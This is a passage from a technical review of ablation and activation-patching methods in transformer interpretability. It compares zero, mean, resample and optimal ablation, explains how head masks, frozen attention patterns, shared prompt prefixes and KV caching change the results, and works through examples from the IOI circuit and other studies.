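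Mean ablation may have found no difference because the two groups matter equally for these problems. A researcher who drops a method for finding no difference may end up with one that produces false differences. In the main experiment, zero-ablating the reasoning heads lowered the same model's AMC score from 66.2 to 59.0, while zero-ablating the original model's heads lowered it to 53.0, which made the reasoning heads look less important. The order was reversed on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where the model scored 26.6 without the reasoning heads and 30.0 without the original model's heads. That test has only 30 problems, so the gap is about one problem.

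The results of zero ablation can also be hard to interpret. When Park and colleagues zeroed a group of heads they had identified using trivia questions, the model scored 0 on all four mathematics and science benchmarks. The model might need these heads for reasoning, or zeroing them might have left it unable to write coherent text. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing any one of the three groups raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to at least 50.0.

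Park and colleagues accept much of this. They treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when nothing replaces them, and they leave resample and optimal ablation to future work. They also defend their approach by pointing to pruning, where engineers delete heads outright. But Li and Janson note that some pruning methods replace the removed part with a trained constant, so an engineer can shrink a model almost as much while keeping something like a head's average output.

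### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson ask how well a model could perform a task without any of the information a component provides about the prompt. They distinguish damage from "deletion", which removes information the model needed, from damage from "spoofing", which inserts misleading information, either by making the prompt look like another one or by contradicting what the other components have computed. In their view, only deletion measures the component's importance.

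An ablation can delete a component's information or replace it with false information, and the resulting losses can differ greatly even though the component carries the same information in both cases. For example, a model might have two possible inputs, each with its own label, and rely on one component to tell them apart. If an ablation only deletes the component's information, a sensible model gives each label a probability of 50%. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of the right label's probability, is then about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's output from the other input, the model gives the right label a probability of zero and the loss is infinite.

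Optimal ablation tries to keep spoofing to a minimum. It replaces the component's output with

*a*\* = the constant *a* that minimises the average of loss(model with the output set to *a*, normal model)

The loss here is the KL divergence, which measures how far the ablated model's next-token probabilities are from the normal ones. Any change in the predictions raises it, so even a head that lowers the right answer's logit gets a positive score.

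Optimal ablation uses the same constant for every prompt, so the constant carries no information about which prompt the model is reading. Zero and mean ablation also use constants, and resample ablation uses a randomly chosen one. The average loss over many constants can't be lower than the loss from the best constant, so optimal ablation has the lowest score of the four by definition.

No formula gives the best constant. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it step by step to lower the loss, which finds a good constant but not necessarily the best one. For the IOI task, they tuned a separate vector for each token position up to the length of the shortest prompt, and one more for all later positions. They then scored all 144 heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small.

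| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score over all components | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0035 |
| Optimal score as a share of this score (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 100% |

For the median component, zero ablation gave a score about nine times as high as optimal ablation did, resample ablation nearly six times as high, and mean ablation three times as high. The gaps between the average scores are even larger, probably because a few components with large scores dominate the averages.

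The methods also rank the components differently. Li and Janson consider the best older method to be replacing a component's output with its output on a paired prompt that differs only in the names. They compared the other methods' rankings with the ranking from this one. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation. Zero ablation can therefore mislead researchers even about which heads matter most.

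Li and Janson attribute the entire excess over the optimal score to spoofing, since the optimal constant carries no more information about the individual prompt than zeros do. But they tuned the constants on IOI prompts, so a constant can supply anything that all these prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next. If the head normally supplies that fact, some of the damage from zero ablation is a real loss that optimal ablation does not count.

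A low optimal score can also understate what a head does in the intact model. Tuning picks the constant that lets the rest of the model recover best, which may bring in components that normally contribute little. Li and Janson acknowledge this risk but doubt that a model has many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because unused mechanisms would waste capacity. However, they test on the IOI task, which has the best-known backup heads.

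They also used optimal ablation to judge whole circuits. For the IOI task, they ran an automated search for small sets of connections that reproduce the model's predictions when everything else is ablated. With mean, resample and paired-prompt replacement, the search found circuits with fewer connections than the published one and 84% to 85% less error. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error.

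Li and Janson count this in favor of their method, because researchers built the published circuit from a detailed understanding of the model. Their argument depends on how good that understanding is, and the understanding rests partly on ablations.

### How the choice changes scores for published circuits

A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains when researchers ablate everything outside it, such as the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the IOI circuit. Miller and colleagues recomputed that figure under different choices:

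- Replacing the ablated outputs with those from a single three-name text, instead of the average over such texts, lowered the score.
- Ablating at every token position, without regard to the positions that the circuit specifies, also lowered it.
- Cutting individual connections between components, instead of replacing whole outputs, raised it.
- Using more texts to compute the average raised it.
- Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages, instead of averaging the logit differences first, raised it.

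With connections cut and the circuit's positions respected, the median score was well above 100%, meaning the circuit alone favored the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because that version of the test most closely matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues described.

The scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the model's normal logit difference on a prompt is close to zero, because the percentage is calculated by dividing by that difference. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used resample ablation and compared full probability distributions instead of percentages. They still found ordinary prompts on which the IOI circuit behaves quite differently from the model.

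Miller and colleagues found similar shifts in two other circuits. One helps Pythia-2.8B name which of three sports an athlete plays. When the researchers mean-ablated the whole model, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When they instead inserted outputs from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0%, and the circuit by itself also scored 0%. This is a clear case of spoofing, because the replacement supplied a wrong answer.

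They conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a circuit until the researcher has also chosen an ablation. Their evidence is a tiny transformer that a compiler built from a known program, so each part's function is known. At each position, the program computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection matters only because it gives a head the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The connection seems unnecessary under resample ablation, which leaves this information in place, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Both results are correct, but only zero ablation treats tracking position as part of the task.

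### Choosing the reference set

Mean and resample ablation remove only what varies across the reference set, so a description of either method is incomplete unless it says which texts are in that set. The IOI study, for example, used reference texts with three names, so the averages still contained the information that a name comes next. If "Mary" had been the correct answer in every reference text, the averages would have contained it too, and mean ablation would have done little damage.

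Averages from ordinary web text would have the opposite problem in this task, because they would also remove the information that a name comes next. A researcher may want this. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for finding the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation for finding the one that determines which name. In the comments on a blog post also titled *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, a reader suggests that averages from web text would work as well as zeros for the first purpose, and the person replying agrees.

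The number of texts averaged matters because an average over a few texts still contains traces of them. The same post, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reports that averaging over only about four texts reproduces the 87% score for the IOI circuit, and that larger sets give higher scores. It suggests that noisy averages bias the model towards particular wrong names, and that this bias cancels out over larger sets.

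Prompts of different lengths create a similar problem. Li and Janson computed a separate average for each token position, but only the longest IOI prompts have a token at the last positions. An average at one of those positions could come from a single prompt, and would then identify that prompt, so they pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

In resample ablation, it matters how closely the two texts match. Li and Janson compared the IOI task with one in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18" with a later year. All prompts in the year task share one template, so a replacement prompt differs only in the event and the years, whereas the IOI prompts come from several templates and can differ at nearly every position. Resample ablation did relatively little damage in the year task and much more in the IOI task. Li and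 Janson attribute the greater damage to the mismatched words, which insert irrelevant and contradictory information along with the wrong names.

The table matches each replacement to the question it suits best.

| Question | Suitable replacement | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do the task if this head is switched off completely? | Zeros | Mistaking the loss of a constant that later layers expect for the loss of information |
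| Does the model use what this head detects about differences between these prompts? | Mean over texts that vary only in the relevant respect | Overlooking information that all the reference texts share |
| Does the answer change if this head responds as it would to another text? | Output from a closely matched text | Counting the harm done by wrong information as a measure of the head's importance |
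| How well could the model do the task without this head's information about the prompt? | Optimal constant | Dismissing a head because the constant helps other components to take over |

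## What a masked forward pass removes

The result of an ablation depends on where the researcher intervenes as well as on the replacement. In a masked forward pass, a researcher runs the model with chosen heads, attention links or connections switched off or replaced. Two researchers who both "zero head 9.6" may remove different things, because a head works in several steps and a mask can act at any of them:

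1. The head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from that position and from each earlier one. This gives one score per position.
2. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one. A head's weights for all positions together are its attention pattern.
3. The head adds up a value vector from each position in proportion to the weights. In GPT-2 small, the result has 64 entries.
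4. The layer puts the results of its 12 heads end to end and multiplies these 768 entries by a matrix, the output projection. The product is the update that the layer's heads add to the residual stream.

### Before and after the output projection

To remove one head, a researcher can replace its 64 entries before step 4. The output of step 4 also has 768 entries, so a researcher can easily zero 64 of those by mistake. That code runs without an error, but it doesn't remove a head, because the projection has already mixed the outputs of all twelve heads.

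Suppose a layer has two heads that each produce a single number, and the residual stream has two entries. On some token, head 1 produces 2 and head 2 produces 1. The output projection has the rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), so the update is

(1 × 2 + 2 × 1, 3 × 2 − 1 × 1) = (4, 5)

Head 1 contributes (2, 6) to this update and head 2 contributes (2, −1). If a token's unembedding vector is (1, −0.5) and the normalisation does nothing, the two masks have these results:

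| Mask | Update | Contribution to the token's logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 5) | 1.5 |
| Head 1 set to zero before the projection | (2, −1) | 2.5 |
| First entry set to zero after the projection | (0, 5) | −2.5 |

The correct mask shows that head 1 was lowering the logit by 1, but the faulty mask makes it look as if head 1 was raising the logit by 4. This is because the faulty mask deletes a 4, half of which came from head 2, and leaves in place the 6 that head 1 wrote to the other entry. A researcher can remove a head's contribution after the projection, but only by computing that contribution, here (2, 6), and subtracting all of it.

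In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found the faulty mask while auditing existing code and measured its effects in GPT-2 small. The task was a minimal case of the copying that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Each prompt contains four random common words, a full stop and the first three words again, so the model should continue with the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads separately, once with each mask, and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct word fell.

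The two sets of scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.057 and no heads in common among their top five. The two scores for a given head differed by 0.067 on average, while the average correct score was only about 0.03. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives again shared no heads. Because the error can't be detected from the faulty code's output, Huang's program includes tests that check whether the mask zeroes exactly the requested entries.

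### Floors, ceilings and controls

Huang also examined how to score a correct ablation. GPT-2 small completed 99.5% of the copying prompts correctly and 0% of a set of simple additions. An ablation can't lower an accuracy of 0%, and it lowers an accuracy near 100% only if it changes which word ranks first. In the copying task, the right word typically had a probability of about 44%. Ablating one of the five most important heads lowered that word's log-probability by 0.41 on average, which would reduce 44% to about 29%. A word with a probability of 29% can still rank first, so accuracy may stay the same even though the word's probability has fallen by a third.

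Huang chose those five heads using half of the 200 copying prompts and tested them on the other half. On the test half, ablating each head alone had an average effect of 0.412. The average was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads, and 0.051 for 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads. None of these sets had an average effect as large as that of the chosen heads (p = 0.001 for both comparisons).

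This control is easy to pass because the ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on the two halves (rank correlation 0.974). The heads with the largest effects on one half were therefore almost certain to beat random heads on the other. The result confirms that the effects are reproducible, but it doesn't show that the heads are involved in copying.

Huang subtracted the heads' effect on the additions from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139, so ablating one of these heads also lowered the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.27. About 8% of random sets of heads had a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). Huang then reran the experiment with 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to report the result. The difference shrank to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274. The heads in GPT-2 small therefore failed the test, but those in DistilGPT2 passed it, with a difference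 of 0.492 (p = 0.001).

The location of the five heads in GPT-2 small also suggests general disruption. Four are in the first two layers, where a change can disturb every later layer, and none is one of the induction heads that Wang and colleagues found in the same model. Several induction heads may do the same work, so ablating them one at a time could miss them. Huang used only zero ablation, so the off-distribution objection applies. The addition problems are also an imperfect control, because ablation can't lower the accuracy of a model that already gets none of them right.

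### Cutting single attention links

A mask can also block a head's attention to particular tokens. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) used this method, called attention knockout, to trace how models retrieve facts. The usual implementation adds minus infinity to the attention score of each blocked token before the softmax. This makes the token's weight exactly zero and scales up the remaining weights so that they still sum to one. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax instead would leave the other weights unchanged.

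For example, suppose a head gives weights of 0.6 to "Mary", 0.3 to "John" and 0.1 to "store". If it gave all its weight to "Mary", it would add 2 to the lead of "Mary" over "John". It would add −1 if it gave all its weight to "John", and 0 if it gave it all to "store". In the normal run it therefore adds 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

| Mask | Weights | Head's contribution | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
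| None | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.90 | – |
| Head's output set to zero | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Link to "Mary" cut, other weights unchanged | 0, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.30 | −1.20 |
| Link to "Mary" cut, other weights rescaled | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | −0.75 | −1.65 |
| Pattern made uniform | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.33 | −0.57 |

Without rescaling, the drop of 1.20 is exactly what the head had copied from "Mary". With rescaling, the drop is 0.45 larger because the head now reads more from "John".

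The side effect of rescaling can be much larger. Heads often give most of their weight to a token that carries little information. If such a token has a weight of 0.95, masking it multiplies every other weight by 20, and a head that had been adding almost nothing now contributes at full strength. Not rescaling avoids this, but the weights then sum to less than one, which never happens in a normal run.

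*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems in models that answer questions about pictures. It replaces the keys and values of the image tokens with averages over 100 images, so the head can still give the image a natural share of its attention but gets no information about that particular image.

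A knockout may also block less than the researcher intends. Geva and colleagues point out that information can cross between two positions before the layer where the researcher cuts the link. They accepted this because they were looking for links that are critical despite such leakage. A large effect is therefore good evidence that a link matters, but a small one may mean that the information took another route.

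Kim and colleagues found such a route in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The prompt asks for the main object in the picture and ends with a label for the model's turn and a colon. Earlier researchers had blocked the flow of image information only to the final token, the colon. That block was incomplete because the heads also carry image information to the label. When Kim and colleagues let only the colon and parts of the label receive image information, the right answer kept 97.7% of its logit, measured with only the most important heads active.

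### Flattening the whole pattern

The last row of the table shows a mask that makes a head read equally from every token, which researchers can apply by accident. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (Patel, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes switching heads off by replacing all of a head's scores with minus one billion, and states that the attention weights then approach zero. But the softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so equal scores give equal weights, whatever their value. With 1,000 tokens, each weight is 0.001.

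If the code follows this formula, a masked head still writes the average of the value vectors to the residual stream. It could also attend to later tokens unless the code reapplies the causal mask after replacing the scores.

Giving a head a uniform attention pattern removes its selectivity but keeps an average of the information from the tokens it can attend to. This is a reasonable way to test whether the selectivity matters, but a poor way to delete the head. It hardly changes a head that already attends broadly, as with the LOCOS masks, and it makes a head that normally attends to one uninformative token add information it otherwise wouldn't.

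### Frozen attention patterns

In an ordinary ablation, later heads recompute their attention patterns from the altered residual stream. Elhage and colleagues, and later Olsson and colleagues, prevented this by first recording every attention pattern during a normal run. In a second run, they removed one head's output and forced all heads to use their recorded patterns. Later heads still copy information from the altered residual stream, but they can't change which positions they attend to.

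When a head's attention pattern is fixed, the head adds up the vectors it reads in fixed proportions, so its output is linear in those vectors. If the model has no MLP layers and its normalisation divisors are also fixed, its logits are exactly the sum of one term for each chain of heads. MLP layers, if the model has them, can still respond nonlinearly.

The result allows some responses and blocks others, so it measures something between a direct and a total effect. Its value can still fall outside the range between those two effects. Suppose head A adds 1.0 to the logit of "Mary". Head B copies part of what A wrote and adds another 0.2. Head C lowers the logit by 0.8, but when A's output is missing, it attends to "Mary" less and lowers the logit by only 0.3.

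| Measurement after removing A | Loss of A | Response of B | Response of C | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | −1.0 | blocked | blocked | −1.0 |
| Frozen patterns | −1.0 | −0.2 | blocked | −1.2 |
| Total effect | −1.0 | −0.2 | +0.5 | −0.7 |

Head C works like the copy-suppression head 10.7 in the IOI circuit, so freezing the attention patterns removes one source of self-repair. Freezing them also hides the effect of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers' attention. A researcher who ablated the S-inhibition heads with frozen patterns would see little damage.

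Researchers at Anthropic ran into the second problem with their attribution graphs, diagrams of how features in a model influence one another and the output on a single prompt. They froze the attention patterns to keep the influences linear. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues explain in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025) that such a graph doesn't show which heads carried an influence or why those heads attended where they did. They write that this made the graphs useless for many prompts.

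In one example, a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after a second "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph has a strong link from the first "Sally" to the answer, which shows that the model copied the name but doesn't show how it found the right word to copy.

The omission is more serious when the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, or whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues traced both answers back to the word "banana", and the features they found there differed somewhat but did not explain the different answers. The answer depended on which heads attended to "banana". One group does so when the stated color fits, and another when it doesn't. When the researchers weakened "yellow" and added "red" in the input that determines where these heads attend, the attention shifted and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

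To recover this information, Kamath and colleagues split the attention scores. A score is a product of two vectors, one from the attending position and one from the position it attends to. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, and researchers can list the pairs that contribute most. In the "Aunt Sally" example, features for the name of an aunt or uncle raised the score. The model named other aunts when the researchers suppressed these features at the first "Sally" in the scores of 3% to 10% of its heads. The method explains attention scores but not attention weights, which also depend on the scores of all the competing positions.

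The same experiment gives a rough measure of how much later attention compensates. Kamath and colleagues report that they had to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. They suspect the Hydra effect is the cause but leave a detailed study for later.

### Masks over many heads at once

Freezing reveals an effect by stopping other heads from compensating. Another approach is to switch off many heads together, which leaves fewer to compensate. Kim and colleagues tried this after masking single heads showed little effect. For 80% of pictures, no single head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the image's contribution to the logit.

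They then ran the model 10,000 times per picture, each time blocking image information in a random 75% of the heads. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the answer's logit from the list of active heads:

predicted logit = constant + sum of the coefficients of the active heads

A head's coefficient estimates how much the logit rises when that head is active, averaged over many combinations of other heads. The regression explained more than 77% of the variance on average in each of ten models, measured on masks not used in the fit.

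A calculation with two heads, A and B, shows what this detects. The heads duplicate each other if either alone can produce an answer worth 1.0, and they form a chain if the answer needs both. The table gives the average loss from removing A when B is switched off at random with different probabilities.

| Chance that B is off | A and B duplicate each other | A and B form a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary ablation of A) | 0 | 1.0 |
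| 12.5% | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Heavy random masking detects duplicate heads, which ordinary ablation misses completely. But it underestimates the importance of heads that work in a chain, because the masking has usually already broken the rest of the chain. With either method, a head's score depends on which other heads are active.

Kim and colleagues' results fit the left column. They ranked heads by their coefficients and counted how many they had to switch on, starting from none, to restore 80% of the logit. This took fewer heads than ranking by single-head ablation or by attention to the image. Masks that blocked more than half of the heads gave better rankings than masks that blocked fewer. Removing the answer also took many more heads than restoring it, especially in larger models, as one would expect if many heads duplicate one another.

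Heavy masking was less destructive in this study than it would be elsewhere because the masked heads could still attend to the text and the task was only to name one object. The method also requires a lot of computation, about 0.8 GPU-hours per picture.

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) learn the mask by optimisation. They multiply each head's output, before the output projection, by a gate between 0 and 1. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the gates to make the right text as probable as possible. A head that doesn't matter could end up with any gate value, so they train the gates from the same starting point once with a small reward for open gates and once with a small reward for closed gates.

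| Gate when training favors open gates | Gate when training favors closed gates | Role of the head |
|---|---|---|
| open | open | facilitating: the task needs it |
| closed | closed | interfering: the task goes better without it |
| open | closed | irrelevant: the task goes equally well either way |

Nam and colleagues repeated the training with ten random seeds on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the heads' roles often changed between seeds. In tests of syntax, between 68% and 73% of the heads were facilitating in at least one run, but at most 1.5% were facilitating in all ten. In mathematics, 18% to 38% were facilitating in all ten. They conclude that a model contains several sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active.

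The two-head example shows how this can happen. If A and B duplicate each other and training favors closed gates, the optimiser can close either gate but not both. A is then facilitating in one run and irrelevant in the next, although the model is the same. Imperfect training may also cause some of the variation, and its effect would look similar. Either way, a single learned mask shows one way the model can do the task, not necessarily the way the intact model does it.

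Even masking many heads at once can miss duplicates if they are in different layers. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied how models continue number sequences when part of the input is corrupted. In a small model without MLP layers, they switched off 4, 6 or all 8 heads of one layer at a time. Accuracy averaged over the layers stayed close to normal. They conclude that the ability doesn't depend on any group of heads within one layer. But one layer could still be an exception, because in a model with ten layers, losing the ability completely in one layer's test would lower the average by only a tenth.

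### When the masked model stops making sense

A mask that disturbs the model more can make it fail in more ways. Patel and colleagues compared two kinds of heads in multilingual models: retrieval heads, which attend to a word in the text as the model copies it, and retrieval-transition heads, which attend to a word in one language as the model writes its translation in another. They masked the top 25 heads of each kind in Qwen2.5-7B. On multiple-choice questions in German, accuracy fell from 40.6% to 34.7% with the retrieval heads masked and to 7.1% with the retrieval-transition heads masked. With 25 random heads masked, it was 39.6%.

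These scores may overstate how much more important the transition heads are for reasoning, because masking them also made more of the model's wrong answers incoherent. Patel and colleagues examined 1,738 German questions that the model had answered correctly before masking and got wrong under each mask, and used another language model to sort the failures. With the retrieval heads masked, 13% of the wrong answers were incoherent, meaning that the model wrote broken sentences or got stuck repeating itself. Most of the others were fluent but lacked a fact that the model needed. With the transition heads masked, 64% were incoherent. In English, the proportion was 10% with the retrieval heads masked and 31% with the transition heads masked.

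A human annotator sorted 50 of the failures without seeing the language model's labels and agreed with them on 39. The annotator and the model both chose either incoherence or missing information for 40 failures, and they agreed on 37 of those.

A masked model may work out the solution but be unable to write it down, so an incoherent answer is not evidence that it can no longer reason. In one German example, the model correctly judged both statements in the question, then repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Patel and colleagues take such failures as a sign that the transition heads turn the model's internal concepts into words of the target language. That is plausible, but the mask itself could also cause the failures. If it flattens the attention patterns, each of the 25 masked heads adds a blend of the whole text to the residual stream, which together might disrupt the writing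 regardless of what the heads normally do.

The random heads don't control for this, because masking them usually leaves the text fluent. Even so, masking 25 random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on mathematics problems in Swahili from 48.0% to 27.2%. A closer control would be a set of heads whose removal makes the text equally incoherent.

Another option is to show that the masked model can still do something similar. Nam and colleagues trained gates to disable one way of giving the model a task and preserve another. They trained on five simple word tasks and tested on a sixth, turning singular nouns into plurals. One mask was meant to stop Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from following a written instruction while leaving it able to infer the task from ten examples. On the test task, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% with the instruction but only to 92% with the examples. The model could evidently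 still form and write plurals, so a general loss of coherence can't explain the failure. The opposite mask reduced accuracy from 98% to 0% with the examples, as intended, but also from 98% to 21% with the instruction, so it had damaged more than the model's ability to learn from examples.

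## Prompts that share a prefix

An intervention can also score zero because the replacement is identical to what it replaces. This happens when a researcher takes the replacement from another prompt that begins with the same words. Every component gives the same output on those words in both runs, so swapping those outputs changes nothing, however much the model relies on the component.

### Why the effect is exactly zero

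In models that read from left to right, only attention heads move information between positions, and they never read from later ones. Write *h*(ℓ, *t*) for the residual stream at position *t* after layer ℓ. It can depend only on the previous layer's values at that position and earlier ones:

*h*(ℓ, *t*) = function of *h*(ℓ−1, 1), …, *h*(ℓ−1, *t*)

The starting value *h*(0, *t*) depends only on the token at *t* and its position. If two prompts have the same first *k* tokens, their starting values are the same at positions 1 to *k*. By the formula, if the two residual streams agree at these positions after one layer, they also agree after the next. So the streams agree at these positions after every layer, and so do the outputs of all heads and neurons.

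If a researcher replaces an output *c* at one of these positions with the output *c̃* from the other prompt, then *c̃* = *c* and the run continues as before. The direct effect, the later components' responses and the change in the normalisation divisor are all zero. (DLA also gives zero at early positions, but only because nothing written there reaches the logits directly.)

Mean ablation also has no effect at the shared words if all the reference texts begin with them, because the average of identical outputs is that same output. Nor does optimal ablation if the researcher tunes a separate constant for each position, because the component's normal output at each shared position is already a constant, and using it does no damage. Zero ablation can still have an effect because it replaces the output with zeros, whatever the other prompts contain.

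Long instructions make the problem common. If every question in a test set follows the same 300-token instruction, resample and mean ablations based on that test set cannot show what a component does while the model reads the instruction.

The result is exact apart from rounding errors, so it is a useful check on the code. A clearly nonzero score at a shared position means there is an error, such as a misalignment between the two prompts.

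### The pair that hides the previous-token heads

In the IOI task, a natural second prompt changes only the repeated name:

- When Mary and John went to the store, **John** gave a drink to
- When Mary and John went to the store, **Mary** gave a drink to

The right answer is "Mary" in the first prompt and "John" in the second, and the prompts are identical before the repeated name. The previous-token heads record "John" at "went", which is in the identical part. Their output there is the same in both runs, so copying it from one run into the other has no effect, even though the induction heads depend on it.

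Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, used pairs of this kind in their main IOI experiments and replaced each head's output at all positions at once. A previous-token head can get a nonzero score in such a test because its output at "gave" differs between the prompts, but that score doesn't measure the record at "went".

Zero ablation at "went" deletes the record, so it can reveal the heads, but it carries the usual risk of putting the model in an unfamiliar state. Wang and colleagues instead took replacement outputs from prompts with three unrelated names, so the two prompts differed from the first name onwards. They let the change act only through the induction heads' keys at "went". Heads 2.2 and 4.11 stood out because replacing their output lowered the logit difference.

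An early difference is necessary to reveal these heads, but not sufficient. In another experiment, Zhang and Nanda replaced the first two names with random ones and kept the second "John". They then restored one head's original output at a time and measured how much of the lead of "Mary" over "John" came back. This identified all three name movers and both negative name movers, but no other heads. A likely reason is that "Mary" no longer appeared in the altered prompt. Unlike heads that write the name themselves, heads that only steer attention can't restore a name that isn't in the prompt.

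The pairs that changed only the repeated name gave almost the opposite result. With them, Zhang and Nanda detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but missed name movers 9.6 and 10.0 under every measure they tried. Both name movers had nonzero effects, but Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected only if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's.

### Choosing what to vary

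*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists what each kind of change to an IOI prompt can trace. The table applies this list to the sentence about Mary and John, and adds whether patching at "went" can have an effect.

| Second prompt | First difference | What the pair traces | Possible effect at "went"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John …, Mary | repeated name | the right name and its position | no |
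| When Mary and John …, Alice | repeated name | whether a name occurs twice | no |
| When John and Mary …, Mary | first name | the right name, but not its position | yes |
| When Alice and Bob …, Carol | first name | all relevant components | yes |

An explanation based on a pair of prompts leaves out whatever the two have in common, even when they don't share a prefix. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". These prompts differ from the start, so activations at the later words can differ too. But both prompts should be completed with a country, so patching between them won't find a component that only detects that the answer is a country.

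They recommend small differences between prompts for exploring a model, because these show what each component tracks. Confirming a proposed circuit requires prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to use. Wang and colleagues therefore did not average over IOI prompts, because that average would have preserved the fact that a name was repeated.

A test of gender bias shows how a shared prefix can hide the part a researcher cares about most. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3-8B whom "she" refers to in sentences such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them". The model gave the stereotyped answer ("nurse" in this example) for 64.8% of sentences of this type and the correct answer for 34.5%.

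Patching from a second prompt that replaces "she" with "he" could not show what the model records about "nurse" when it processes that word, because both professions come before the pronoun, where the two prompts first differ. The stereotype may first affect the model's computation at "nurse". Haklay and colleagues point out that any single choice of second prompt would isolate only part of the circuit. They used mean ablation instead, averaging over 16 examples that included both pronouns and both orders of the professions.

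Researchers who use patching should therefore report the first token at which the prompts differ and not treat zero effects at earlier positions as evidence. To test those positions, they need another pair of prompts or replacement activations from texts that begin differently.

### Cached prefixes

Shared text causes a different problem when researchers reuse computations to save time. As a model reads a prompt, it stores the keys and values of every token at every layer in the KV cache, so it can generate further tokens without processing the prompt again. If many prompts begin with the same text, the model needs to compute that part of the cache only once. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) describes how vLLM, a program for running language models, does this automatically. vLLM divides the input into blocks, of 16 tokens by default, and reuses the stored keys and values for any block it has already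 processed.

Suppose a researcher caches "When Mary and John went to the store," without a mask, then switches off head 4.11 and runs the model on "John gave a drink to". The head is now ablated only in the continuation:

- **Full ablation:** head 4.11 is off at "went" → the later layers' keys at "went" lack its record of "John" → the induction heads at the second "John" lose this signal.
- **Cached prefix:** head 4.11 is on at "went" → the cached keys contain its record of "John" → the induction heads at the second "John" still find it.

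The cached version tests whether the model needs the head while processing the continuation, given that it processed the prefix with the head intact. A small effect therefore doesn't show that the model could do without the head altogether.

If the prediction comes from a position in the continuation, the two versions give exactly the same result in these cases:

- The head is in the last layer. Later positions can read what a head wrote in the prefix only through the attention heads of a later layer, and here there are none.
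- The replacement is the same as the head's normal output throughout the prefix. This is true of a mean ablation if all the reference texts begin with the same prefix.

In other cases, the difference depends on how much information later heads take from the prefix and how much of that information came from the masked head. It should usually be largest for early heads that prepare information for later ones, such as the previous-token heads. A pair of prompts with a long shared prefix also hides these heads.

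Caching the whole prompt is worse, because the model predicts the first new token from the prompt's last position. If the cached run in the IOI task includes the final "to", the model has already computed the logits for "Mary" and "John" before the mask takes effect. Every head would then have an ablation score of zero.

Automatic caching could cause these errors without the researcher noticing. *PrefixBench-H100* describes vLLM as identifying a block by its input, so vLLM might reuse a block computed before the researcher masked a head, or reuse a masked block in a later run that was meant to be normal. To prevent this, the researcher can turn caching off or compute a separate cache for each mask.

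### Replacing a cached prompt

*Probing the Prompt KV Cache* (Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models still use the cached prompt while they write an answer. The researchers tested four chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. After each model read a problem normally, they replaced the cached keys and values of all prompt tokens from a chosen layer upwards.

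They compared two replacements, one all zeros and the other taken from a filler prompt of the same length. The filler prompt had the usual chat formatting but repeated the letter "a" in place of the user's question.

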